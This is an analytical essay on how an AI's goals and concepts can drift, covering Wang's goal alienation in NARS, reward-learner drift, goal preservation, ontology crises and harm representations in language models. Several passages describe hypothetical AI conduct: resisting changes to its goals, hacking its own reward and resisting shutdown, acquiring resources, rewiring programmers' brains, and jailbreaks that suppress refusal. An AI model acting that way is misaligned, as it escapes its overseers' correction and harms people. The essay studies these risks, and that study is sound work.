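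The system always has more goals than it can attend to, so it divides its processing time by priority and keeps deleting low-priority goals. Original goals have no permanent advantage. Wang writes that the dominant goals at a given moment need not be original ones, although a system may eventually settle into a fairly stable set of goals that forms part of its "personality". He calls intelligence "morally neutral" because designers can start a system with any goals. He thus agrees with the orthogonality thesis about a system's initial goals, but he does not expect those goals to stay dominant.

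The rules a system uses to derive goals can turn a harmless goal into a harmful one. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) describes a system that has learned two things about a button. When a light is on, pressing the button is followed by hurt 70% of the time. In general, pressing it is followed by no hurt 90% of the time. The system's designers want it to avoid being hurt, so they give it the goal "no hurt". Since pressing the button usually leads to "no hurt", the system derives the goal of pressing it. Because 90% is higher than 70%, it may press the button even when the light is on.

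Xu traces the mistake to treating "avoid hurt" as if it meant "bring about an absence of hurt". He adds a separate kind of goal, an "anti-goal", for things to avoid. He tested it in a small program that pressed the button at random for 80 steps and then, for another 80, chose whether to press it. The program learned to press or hold back correctly in all four situations he had prepared. This shows that the new rules work in the cases they were written for, each of which involved only a few concepts.

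### Goal alienation

Wang uses "goal alienation" to describe a derived goal that persists after it has stopped serving the goal it came from, and may even interfere with that goal. He bases the idea on the psychologist Gordon Allport's "functional autonomy". Allport's 1937 paper *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* gives the example of a former sailor who longs for the sea. The man may first have gone to sea to earn a living, but he still misses it when he no longer needs the money. Wang extends the idea from people to all intelligent systems.

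In an ordinary program, a subroutine ends when the routine that called it has finished with it. Once NARS derives a goal, however, it processes that goal independently and does not permanently keep the link to the parent goal. Keeping every link would take a lot of computing resources. If each goal had just two parents, tracing one goal back ten generations would mean following 1,024 paths and checking the beliefs along each.

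A system also has good reason to keep some goals whose original purpose has gone. A student who learns to cook because he can't afford restaurants may later earn enough to eat out every night, but he should keep the skill, since he may lose his job or have children. A system with insufficient knowledge cannot be sure which of its old goals will be useful again. It may also have acquired new reasons to pursue them.

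Wang thinks that much of what people admire in one another comes from goal alienation. People now enjoy music and games for their own sake, whatever purposes these once served, and many of the best scientists and athletes simply love what they do. He argues that a system could avoid goal alienation only by deriving only those goals it could prove consistent with its original ones. In his view, this would make it a conventional computer, so banning goal alienation would mean banning intelligence.

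But designers could build a system that derives goals from uncertain evidence, as Wang wants, and gives each goal an expiry date. The system could also keep full records of where a goal came from only for the few goals that might do serious harm. Some alienated goals would still go unnoticed, so Wang is right that designers cannot rule them out with certainty, but he has not shown that they must be common.

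### A worked example

Suppose an assistant based on NARS has the original goal of helping people. It notices that quick answers help, adopts quickness as a goal, and then receives evidence that quick answers no longer help. The formulas below come from Wang's specification, but the figures are illustrative and don't come from running NARS.

Wang represents the support for a belief by two numbers. If w is the total amount of evidence and w⁺ is the amount in favour, then

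f = w⁺ / w  and  c = w / (w + k)

The frequency, f, is the share of the evidence in favour. The confidence, c, approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. The constant k, usually 1, determines how much evidence the system needs to reach high confidence. A desire-value also consists of f and c, because Wang defines it as the support for the statement that an event leads to the state the system desires.

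In its first 20 conversations, the assistant answers quickly and helps the user 18 times. Its belief that quick answers help has a frequency of 18/20 = 0.9 and a confidence of 20/21 ≈ 0.95. Let the desire-value of helping people be f = 1 and c = 0.9. Wang's specification derives the desire-value of a means from the belief (f₁, c₁) and the desire-value of the goal (f₂, c₂). Xu shows that the formula for this step is the one Wang uses for deduction:

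f = f₁f₂  and  c = f₁c₁f₂c₂

Quickness therefore gets a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 × 0.95 × 1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77. To compare desire-values, we can combine the two numbers into an expectation:

e = c(f − ½) + ½

This gives 0.81 for quickness. Wang lets a system pursue an event if a similar combination of the event's desirability and feasibility exceeds a threshold above 0.5. If the assistant is practically certain that it can answer quickly, the test is roughly whether e exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the assistant adopts quickness as a goal.

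Users then start asking harder questions. In the next 80 conversations, the assistant still answers quickly but helps only 20 times. The table shows the desire-value that quickness would have if the assistant derived it from each set of conversations alone.

| Conversations | Times the quick answer helped | Belief that quick answers help (f, c) | Desire-value of quickness (f, c) | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
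| First 20 | 18 | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Next 80 | 20 | 0.25, 0.99 | 0.25, 0.22 | 0.44 |
| All 100 | 38 | 0.38, 0.99 | 0.38, 0.34 | 0.46 |

An assistant that first considered the question after all 100 conversations would not adopt quickness as a goal. But this assistant adopted it earlier and kept no link between the goal and the belief that justified it. When the belief changes, the desire-value stays at 0.81, so the assistant keeps rushing its answers.

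Even if the system derives the desire-value again, it may not stop. Suppose its users repeat the instruction to help people, and it applies this to what it learned in the later 80 conversations. Wang uses a revision rule to combine separate bodies of evidence. *NARS as an AGI*, a summary of the design, describes this rule as a weighted average. The weight of a desire-value is kc/(1 − c), which is about 3.4 for the old one and 0.29 for the new one. Combining them gives a frequency of 0.85, a confidence of 0.79 and an expectation of 0.77, still well above the threshold. It would take ten such rounds, covering 800 conversations, to bring the expectation below 0.6.

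The new evidence has so little effect because the deduction formula multiplies the confidence by the frequency of the belief. When the assistant learns that quick answers seldom help, it loses a reason to be quick but gains hardly any reason to slow down. If it also had misleading people as an anti-goal, in Xu's sense, and learned that its quick answers misled them, it would have a strong reason to slow down.

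The result also depends on the formula. According to Xu, Wang's book on the logic does not specify these functions for particular goal rules, and earlier work sometimes used the simpler c = c₁c₂ for reasoning about goals. With that formula, the old desire-value would have a weight of 6 and the new one a weight of 8. The combined expectation would fall to 0.53, and the assistant would give up quickness after a single round. How long a goal persists after its justification is gone therefore depends partly on design, even in a system of the kind Wang describes.

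### Drift in systems that learn from reward

Goals can also drift in a system that does not derive them by explicit reasoning. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues (2018) use "motivation drift" to mean a learned change in what an agent wants, as when someone comes to like mushrooms. They compare agents with an explicit goal, which choose whatever they predict will best achieve it, with reward learners, which repeat actions that led to reward in similar circumstances. What a reward learner wants depends on how strongly different things reward it. They think humans are mostly reward learners. When a hungry person finds food, for example, the brain releases dopamine, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to the food.

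In such a learner, things that predict a reward become rewarding themselves. Money is worth having at first only for what it buys, but people come to want it for its own sake. A standard learning rule shows how a signal acquires value. After each experience, the learner changes the signal's value V by a fraction α of the difference between V and the reward r that followed:

V ← V + α(r − V)

If a bell comes before food worth 1, and the learning rate α is 0.5, the bell's value rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. If the food stops coming, the same rule lowers the value again. Under this rule, the drift therefore corrects itself as long as the learner keeps meeting the signal without the reward. The drift lasts only if the signal becomes a reward in its own right, so that hearing the bell is enough to keep the learner seeking it. Herd and colleagues think this happens in people, and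 they point to people who collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry.

The obvious remedy is for the designers to write a fixed goal into the agent and let nothing else acquire value by association. Before each action, the agent has to work out whether the action serves that goal. An assistant built this way would stop favoring quick answers as soon as it predicted that they no longer helped.

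This makes the agent more vulnerable to another kind of change. The goal's wording stays the same, but the agent's concepts may come to cover different things as it learns, which Herd and colleagues call "representation drift". They think motivation drift partly protects people against this. For example, a Christian who helps the poor because God commands it may keep helping them after she loses her faith, because she has come to value helping in itself. An agent whose only fixed goal was to obey God would have no reason to help them once it stopped believing in God.

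An agent whose goals can spread by association is more likely to alter its own motivation deliberately, which Herd and colleagues call "motivation hacking". They imagine a device that would keep someone in ecstasy for the rest of her life, switching off only long enough for her to look after her body. If she judges the offer by her present goals, such as raising her children, she refuses it because she would stop caring about them. If she simply wants as much reward as possible, she accepts. An AI that could edit its own reward system would always have such a device available. It might then become dangerous even if it wanted only its own reward, because humans could interrupt that reward by switching the AI off.

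Designers could make an AI predict an action's effects on the world and judge them by its current goals, even when the action would change those goals. Herd and colleagues accept that this might work in principle, even for a reward learner, but doubt it would work in practice. Predicting the results of every action takes far more computation than remembering which actions have been rewarded. People seem to make such predictions for only some of their decisions. As a compromise, Herd and colleagues suggest that an AI could follow learned habits when choosing what to think about but make full predictions before acting.

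An AI could also keep its goals but deceive itself about whether it had achieved them. Herd and colleagues give the example of an agent that values fluffy bunnies and decides to simulate them because real ones need food and space. To prevent this, a designer would again have to specify the goal exactly by hand, so that simulated bunnies did not count.

Herd and colleagues argue that fixing goals by hand prevents motivation drift and reduces the risk of hacking, but exposes the agent to changes in its concepts. Flexible goals, like those of humans, cope better with new concepts but can drift, and the agent may alter them. They base these claims on reasoning about types of design and on what is known about human and animal brains. They didn't test any AI system, so they can identify which risks trade off against each other but not how large each one is. Some designs may fall between the two.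 Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, has proposed rules that would let goals change, but more slowly.

### Would an agent protect its final goals?

The main reply to Wang is that he has described changes in instrumental goals only. Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI's instrumental goals would change with experience, but he thought that an advanced AGI would have reason to preserve its final goals. In the argument, which he took from Bostrom, an agent judges its options by its current final goals. It can foresee that if those goals change, its later actions will serve the new ones, so it should usually expect the change to leave its current goals less well served. It therefore has an instrumental reason to prevent the change. An AI whose final goal was to protect a forest, for example, would avoid coming to value timber more than living trees, because it could foresee that it would then cut the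 forest down.

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that AI systems' drive to improve themselves will lead them to clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. He expects almost all such systems to protect this function from modification. They would also protect whatever measures how well they are doing, which would rule out the kind of hacking that worries Herd and colleagues.

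This reply is strong in the case of the assistant in the worked example. If the assistant's final goal is to help people, its attachment to quickness is a mistake by its own standards. It therefore has reason to look for such mistakes and to keep better records of where its goals came from. It should get better at this as it becomes more capable. Wang's condition makes such errors possible, but it also gives an adaptive system a reason to correct the serious ones.

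An agent with a reason to prevent a change in its goals may still be unable to do so. It first has to foresee the change, and the doctor who slowly came to prescribe to please a drug company probably did not. In Yudkowsky's example of refusing a pill that makes murder enjoyable, somebody offers the change openly, but learning can alter an agent's goals without the agent ever deciding on it. An agent could guard against this by keeping copies of its earlier goals and comparing them with its present ones, but the comparison would use some of its limited resources.

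An agent can also have reason to change its final goals on purpose. Omohundro allows that some exceptional systems would want to modify their utility functions. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, consider an agent that does so to deter blackmail. Suppose an AI's goal is to protect a forest, and a rival threatens to burn part of it unless the AI hands over money. If the AI could visibly make itself stop caring about any tree that somebody threatens, rivals would gain nothing by making threats. More of the forest might then survive, so the AI's present goal would favour changing that goal.

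The argument is harder to apply to a system that has no separate, explicit final goal. In NARS, "original" and "derived" describe only where a goal came from, and the system pursues both kinds in the same way. Wang defines an event's desire-value by how far the event leads to "the desired state", but he calls this state "virtual". It is the designer's summary of whatever goals the system has at the time, and NARS does not store a description of it.

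Suppose the assistant considers giving up its goal of being quick. Its goal of helping people is a reason to do so, but the goal of being quick is a reason not to, since the assistant would then answer more slowly. If quickness has become the stronger goal, the assistant has more reason to keep it. The assistant protects its goals, as Muehlhauser expected, but it protects whichever ones are strongest at the moment, including those that have lost their original purpose. His conclusion that only instrumental goals would change therefore does not follow for such a system, and goal protection could make an alienated goal harder to remove.

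Omohundro could answer that such a system would not stay this way. In *AGI 08 Talk: The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagines a chess-playing system whose designers also want it to play checkers. Before each action, it has to decide how much weight to give each game. If it never settled on the weights, it might waste its time setting up one board and then the other. A utility function would set them. A system with many conflicting goals might therefore give itself an explicit final goal and begin to protect it.

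But the assistant would have to base the function on the goals it had when it wrote it. If quickness was already dominant, the function would fix it in place. The assistant would also need to weigh outcomes it had never considered. Wang argues in his 2012 paper on managing motivations that a system with limited resources cannot even take all its existing goals into account in each decision. The assistant might work out exact weights for familiar choices, such as chess against checkers, but have only rough, changeable preferences about the rest. Humans seem to be like this. A recovering alcoholic may work hard to protect his resolve not to drink, yet let his views on politics and friendship change over the years.

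When someone posted an extract from the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the vagueness is in our descriptions of an agent's goals, and that the goals are precise if we can define them formally. A running program's behaviour is definite, and somebody with enough patience could write down a function that its choices maximise, though the function might refer to everything that has ever happened to the program. But the argument for goal protection requires that the program itself use this function to judge changes to its goals, and being able to write the function down does not show that it does.

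So Muehlhauser's reply works best for an agent that has an explicit final goal and can foresee what would change it. Designers who tried to build such an agent would face the first half of Herd and colleagues' dilemma, because they would have to write a goal that kept its meaning as the agent's concepts changed.

### Keeping dangerous drives from dominating

Wang agrees with Omohundro that an AI is very likely to derive goals such as protecting itself and acquiring resources, whatever its original goals are. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), he calls this "only half of the story", because the system also has other goals and need not pursue resources above everything else. Everyone has goals that would be dangerous if nothing else mattered, but most people who want money wouldn't rob a friend to get it. Wang concludes that designers should keep such goals from becoming dominant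 rather than try to stop them from forming.

This is sensible, since an AI with no interest in resources could hardly plan a journey. It also fits the way NARS makes decisions. If an assistant wanted more computer memory, its goal of leaving enough for other users could lower the desire-value of taking it. But this works only if the other goals are strong enough and the system recognises the conflict in time. Under Wang's rules, drives of this kind seem likely to be especially hard to outweigh, because resources are useful for so many purposes.

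Suppose an AI has ten separate original goals, and more memory would help with all of them. Let each goal give "acquire more memory" a desire-value with a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.5. Each goal alone then produces an expectation of 0.7, which is too low to make the AI pursue memory if the threshold is 0.8. NARS merges desire-values from different goals with the same revision rule as before. With k = 1, the ten together have a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91, and the expectation rises to 0.86, so the AI pursues more memory. A derived goal that serves almost every other goal can become dominant in this way without any goal alienation, and the designers would have to give the AI equally strong reasons for restraint.

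Wang's comparison with humans also leaves out much of what keeps people with dangerous motives in check. A man who cares only about money still has to deal with employers, neighbours and the police, and can't easily overpower them all. One commenter on Muehlhauser's dialogue with Wang asked how dangerous an average person would be to everyone else if he had significantly superhuman power.

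## Fuzzy and changing concepts

Even if designers could permanently fix the wording of an AI's final goal, its behavior could still change if its concepts behind words such as "harm", "happiness" or "human" changed. Suppose a hospital assistant has the permanent goal of never harming a patient. Its behavior depends on its concept of harm, meaning whatever it uses to sort events into those that count as harm and those that don't. If that concept includes the pain of an injection, the assistant will refuse to give vaccines. If the concept later changes to exclude that pain, the assistant will start giving them, although the wording of its goal has not changed.

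Three problems with concepts are easy to confuse. First, a concept may be vague, with no sharp boundary, so that even someone who knows all the facts can't decide some cases. Second, a system that learns a concept from examples may draw a boundary that fits every example but differs from the one its teachers intended. Third, a concept that was clear at the start may come to cover different things as the system learns more about the world. More examples can correct a misplaced boundary, but they can't make a vague concept sharp or show how a concept should change after a discovery nobody has made yet.

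### Borderline cases of harm

An old man in hospital cannot sleep, and the assistant may give him a sedative. A tiny dose would be harmless, and a dose large enough to stop his breathing would clearly be harmful. Between the two, each extra milligram leaves him slightly drowsier the next morning, but no single milligram turns a harmless dose into a harmful one. Two doctors who agree on every fact about him could still disagree about whether that drowsiness is a harm or an acceptable side effect of a good night's sleep.

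Programmers could treat harm as a matter of degree and have the assistant score each dose between 0 and 1. But the assistant must either give the dose or withhold it, so it needs a cut-off, and no fact about the man determines where that should be. It can't always stay well away from the borderline either, because withholding the sedative leaves him sleepless, which may also harm him. The cut-off matters even more if another goal pushes the assistant towards it. An assistant told to run the ward with as few night nurses as possible, without harming anyone, would tend to give each patient the largest dose that still counted as harmless.

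Wang regards vague goals as normal for an intelligent system. In a 2012 paper on managing motivations, Wang recommends that an AGI have many goals, some exact and fully achievable, others vague and only partly achievable. For a hospital assistant, getting a patient to the scanner by three o'clock would be an exact goal, while keeping her comfortable would be a vague one.

In Wang's design, a concept's meaning also depends on context. According to *NARS as an AGI*, that meaning consists of the concept's relations to other concepts, and a system with limited resources normally uses only some of those relations in any one task. Its experience and current situation influence which ones it uses. An assistant that has just dealt with a patient's fall might connect sedatives mainly with falls and refuse a dose it would have allowed the day before.

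Vagueness alone does not rule out every guarantee. Designers could still promise that the assistant will never do anything that everyone would call harm, as long as its concept of harm gets the clear cases right.

### Examples that leave the boundary open

But a learner can agree with its teachers about every clear case they show it and then go wrong on one they never thought of. Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Magical Categories* (2008), which criticizes a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that they were rewarded when people were happy.

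A small example shows how much the training cases leave undecided. Suppose a machine describes each thing it sees by whether it is a living person's face, whether it has a mouth that curves upwards, and whether it is large enough to see without a microscope. These answers can combine in eight ways, and a concept may include or exclude each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible concepts. The teachers show the machine smiling people, frowning people and boats, and label only the smiling people as smiles. The labels cover three of the eight combinations, which leaves 2⁵, or 32, concepts that fit them all. Half of these also count a microscopic drawing of a smiley face as a smile.

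With n yes-or-no questions, there are N = 2ⁿ combinations of answers and 2ᴺ possible concepts. Labelling k of the combinations still leaves 2^(N − k) concepts that fit the labels. In Yudkowsky's example, a black-and-white image 256 dots wide and 256 high, n is 65,536, and no realistic number of labelled pictures could reduce the possibilities to one. The learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some of the concepts that fit its examples over others. The concept it learns depends on this bias and may not be the correct one, which depends on what its teachers want.

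If an AI's goal was to produce smiles, and its concept of a smile included the microscopic drawings, it could behave well for years. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it could manufacture things at the scale of molecules, it might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

Testing the machine on new pictures might not reveal the problem. Yudkowsky retells a story, which he says may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They used half of their 200 photographs for training, and the network classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tried the network on its own photographs, the results were no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Their test could not expose this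 because the test photographs followed the same pattern.

Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool. Yudkowsky answered that telling a drawing from a face is easy, but deciding whether the drawing should count as a smile is a different task. Someone sorting paintings would count the Mona Lisa as smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard finds it obvious that a molecular smiley face is not a smile because he knows what he wants his AI to do.

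New technology also creates cases that the old examples could not have covered. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose family fought in court over ending her life support. An AI trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not work out whether switching off her life support would be murder, because the considerations that matter in her case played no part in how anyone labelled the pictures.

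Even if many concepts are possible, a machine will not necessarily choose a strange one. Children also face many possible concepts, yet they learn what a smile is from relatively few examples and usually agree about new ones, presumably because they generalise in similar ways. Designers therefore depend on how their system generalises, and they have to find out by experiment whether it does so as people do.

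### When knowledge changes a concept

A system that starts with the right concept may still lose it through the representation drift described in the previous section. Herd and colleagues give the example of a person who decides that cows count as pets and therefore deserve the protection and affection people give to pets.

A farm robot might have the goal of protecting pets. It counts an animal as a pet if the animal has at least seven of ten traits that the robot has found in cats and dogs. At first it knows of only four of these traits in cows, so it loads the cows onto the lorry to the slaughterhouse. Over the years it sees that cows also recognise the farmer, play, and pine when left alone. That makes seven traits, so the robot now counts cows as pets and blocks the lorry. Neither its goal nor its rule for counting traits has changed, and everything it has learned about cows is true.

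The farmer would call this a malfunction, but a vegetarian might call it moral progress. Freezing an AI's concepts would rule out such progress, as fixing its values would, and would also prevent much of its learning.

Changes in the concept of happiness could be more dangerous. Herd and colleagues point out that nobody has a physical description of human happiness and that we may not know exactly what we mean by the word. They imagine an AI that first makes people happy in ordinary ways, then learns more about the brain and concludes that it could achieve its goal better by forcing heroin on them.

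Herd and colleagues think it would help to have the AI check with people first, but an instruction such as "Check with me before you do anything I might not like" also contains words whose meaning can drift. Designers could tell the AI to obey particular people and define exactly who they are. But a flaw in the definition might lead the AI to obey the wrong person, and somebody might exploit a rigid definition to gain control of it.

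### Diamonds, corridors and souls

Writers on alignment use an imaginary AI, whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, to test whether a precise scientific definition would solve the problem. They chose diamond because it seems to have an exact definition, as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification*, an article on this example, supposes that the programmers know about atoms but not about what is inside them. In the AI's model of the world, carbon atoms are basic objects labelled "6", and the AI's goal is to maximise the number of 6-objects attached to exactly four other 6-objects.

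The AI then discovers nuclear physics. Its best new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no objects labelled "6", so its goal no longer refers to anything in the model. A person would realise that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and carry on making diamonds. Nobody has a general method for making an AI do the same. If its programmers allowed it to consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, it might conclude that it was living in a simulation run by a giant computer made of such atoms. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, and nobody can predict what that would lead it to do in our universe.

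Even the sensible translation requires a decision, because the original definition does not settle whether diamond made from carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as other carbon but is heavier, because its nuclei have eight neutrons and most carbon nuclei have six. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work, allows any number of neutrons, a rule that programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have written. "Ontology identification" compares the choice to asking whether chimpanzees are persons. Once we know that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of ours but not our ability to use complex language, we have to decide how much those parts matter to us, because the old concept of a person does not settle it.

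An agent's "ontology" is its model of what exists and how it behaves. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a method for translating a goal from an old ontology into a new one. The method looks for a map φ that gives, for each state s in the new model, the probability φ(t | s) that it corresponds to each state t in the old one. It chooses the map, together with one in the other direction, so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. The agent then values a new state by averaging the values of the old states to which it may correspond:

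U_new(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U_old(t)

De Blanc tested this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four places and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. The agent then switches to a corrected model with five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two left ends and the two right ends with each other, and split the new middle place almost equally between the two old inner places. The agent's goal was therefore still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

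The same map gives a less natural answer for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, it would now value that place at 1 and the middle place at about 0.5, although nothing in the original goal made the middle half as good. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models.

He considered avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since its senses stay the same when its theories change. AIXI's goal has this form. But an agent whose goal was to see diamonds could achieve it by holding a picture of a diamond in front of its camera.

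Sometimes the old goal refers to something that doesn't exist in the new model. The physicist Max Tegmark's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence: the Physics Challenge* (2014) describes an AI with the goal of maximising the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and learns that there are no souls. De Blanc's formula could still produce numbers for such an AI, but we couldn't use them to work out what the people who wrote the goal would want instead. Some might want it to keep encouraging compassion, and others might want it to switch itself off.

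Tegmark worries that other goals, such as making human life as meaningful as possible, could also turn out to be undefined. He thinks only goals stated in physical quantities, such as energy or the arrangement of particles, are certain to stay well defined, and he sees no reason to expect any of these to keep humanity alive. The diamond example suggests that he is too optimistic about physical goals. Energy and particles are also concepts from our present theories, and physicists once thought atoms were basic.

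### Loosemore's reply

All these examples involve an AI that is brilliant at science but applies its goal in ways a child could see were wrong. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thinks no such AI could exist. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) criticizes scenarios like MIRI's story of the people in jars, and another in which a machine told to make people happy puts them all on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argues that if a person proposed this as the way to universal happiness, we would doubt her sanity.

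Loosemore argues that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would know that it can make mistakes. It would know that abstract concepts lack clear boundaries, that new information can overturn old beliefs, and that limited resources often force it to cut its reasoning short. If it went ahead with the dopamine plan after its programmers told it that the plan results from an error in its design, it would have to treat its own conclusion as beyond question, which contradicts what it knows about itself. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, adds that a machine that ignored such strong evidence once would presumably have done so throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

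Loosemore blames the scenarios on an assumption that an AI must reason from explicit statements and pursue an explicit goal. He prefers a design he calls "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. In such a system, the concept of happiness would have no single definition but would depend on its many connections to laughter, health, friendship, free choice and so on. The dopamine drip would satisfy the constraint about pleasure but violate most of the others, so the system would reject it. Loosemore notes that people, about seven billion of them, are already intelligences of this kind, while nobody has built a purely logical general intelligence.

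Many weak constraints could keep a concept steady because each has little effect on its own. Suppose a system rates a plan by averaging 100 scores between 0 and 1. If it learns something that wrongly raises one score from 0 to 1, the rating rises by only 0.01. But if one discovery raises 60 scores by the same amount, the rating rises by 0.6. The constraints therefore protect a concept well against isolated errors but poorly against a change that affects many of them together. The farm robot's concept of a pet depended on ten traits, and it still changed when the robot got to know cows better. Loosemore gives people as examples of this design, but people have disagreed for centuries about whom it is wrong to harm.

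A commenter on the longer paper gave the main counter-reply. Suppose programmers write a rule called B001, their best attempt at defining benevolence, and give an AI the goal of maximising whatever B001 measures. The AI becomes superintelligent and realises that people meant something else, B002. It can believe both that people meant B002 and that its goal is B001, because both are true. Its admission that it might be mistaken does not help, because it is not mistaken about either. It would change its goal to B002 only if its design gave it a reason to act on what people meant.

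Loosemore answered that the commenter was repeating the scenario the paper had refuted. Another commenter asked whether an AI driven to seek the truth would come to care about real benevolence. Such an AI would find out what benevolence is, but it might not act on that knowledge. Tegmark notes that people have discovered why their sexual desires evolved and still use contraceptives.

Herd and colleagues reply to Loosemore along similar lines. An AI cannot apply all its intelligence to a goal if the part that controls its motives uses definitions that humans wrote. Designers deliberately separate this part from the rest of the AI to stop its motives from drifting as it learns. Loosemore's argument therefore works best for a design that uses the same rich concepts to understand people and to choose its actions. Such an AI would be much less likely to do something absurd, but everything it learned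 could affect what it pursued, so nobody could guarantee that its goals would stay the same.

They also disagree about checks on an AI's plans. Yudkowsky had considered adding code that compares the plans with what the programmers intended, but he feared that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore replied that an AI required to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone. He is right if the requirement comes before every other goal and covers every action. Even then, the requirement's concept of asking would have to exclude, for example, asking in a way designed to get a yes.

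### Exact code and vague words

The rule B001 seems to support the LessWrong commenter from the previous section, who objected that the vagueness lies only in our descriptions of an agent's goals. B001 is code that returns a definite result for every input, as does a trained neural network. If a network gives each picture a score and counts anything above 0.5 as a smile, a picture scoring 0.4999 does not count as a smile, one scoring 0.5001 does, and no picture is a borderline case.

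The objection is correct for a system whose goal is fixed code that the system's learning can't alter. If the code is also short and concerns something measurable, its exactness can help designers, as with the fixed dose cap in the dispensing program described earlier.

Code that refers to harm or happiness has to match a human concept that has no exact boundary. A 2017 research agenda from MIRI described what an AI's operators intend as a "complex, vague, fuzzy, context-dependent notion". Exact code still has to draw a line somewhere, and people may be unpleasantly surprised by where it falls. Designers cannot find that line by reading the millions of numbers in a neural network. They can test how the network scores a particular case, such as a molecular smiley face, but only if they have thought of that case.

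A judge's brain is also in a definite state at every moment, so there may be an exact answer to how she would rule on any case right now. This does not help a lawyer who has to tell a client whether the court will find a contract "reasonable" next year. Designers face the same difficulty in predicting a system that keeps learning, because each experience may change the function its code computes.

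### What language models have learned

Large language models have made it possible to test how well machines learn concepts such as harm. Developers first train these neural networks to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. They then train the models further, in a stage called post-training, to make them helpful and to discourage harmful answers. The collection includes many people's arguments about borderline cases, which Hibbard's labelled faces would not have supplied.

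In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, showed that one part of alignment was easier than MIRI had thought. The model gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally followed people's intentions rather than their literal words. Barnett distinguished between an AI that understands human values, an explicit function that reports how good an outcome is, and an AI that cares about good outcomes. He thought MIRI had expected even such a function to be hard to produce. Yet people could soon ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

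Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected superintelligences to have trouble modelling reality accurately. This fits much of his earlier writing, but "Magical Categories" also describes the real problem of Friendly AI as conveying the boundaries of a concept like "good". Barnett's evidence weakens that claim for ordinary cases, but it does little to show how a model would classify cases as unfamiliar to us as life support would have been to the ancient Greeks.

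Researchers have since looked for concepts of harm inside the models. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and they search for a direction, a particular pattern of change in those numbers, that corresponds to a property such as harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that the direction for harmfulness differs from the direction for refusal. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A detector based on this internal representation identified unsafe requests about as well as Llama Guard, a model trained specifically for that task.

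This result supports both Loosemore and his critics. The models' concept of harm agrees with people's labels often enough to be useful, as Loosemore would expect of a system made of many small interacting parts. But a model can represent a request as harmful and still carry it out, which is the problem his critics described.

The concept is also more complicated than a single line between harmful and harmless. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 11 categories of risk in three models. They took the direction for each category in a model's internal states and removed whatever it shared with the direction for harm in general. If harm in general pointed east and one kind of harm pointed north-east, only the northward part would remain. They then pushed the internal states along this remainder. It still carried information about harmfulness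 in some categories but not in others, and the pattern was similar across the three models. This suggests that the pattern is not an accident of one model, though it does not show that people divide up harms in the same way.

There is less evidence about whether such concepts stay stable during further training, and most of it concerns what models say. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) tracked the values that models expressed at different stages of post-training. Post-training often uses preference data, which are pairs of answers with the better one marked. Using artificial data whose values they could control, Bhatia and colleagues found that different training algorithms produced different values from the same preferences. This resembles Yudkowsky's argument about smiles, in that the examples alone did not determine the result.

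Further training can also weaken a model's good behaviour without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), models gave more harmful answers after researchers trained them on harmless material. Because the experiment measured only answers, it cannot show whether the models' concept of harm changed or just their tendency to act on it.

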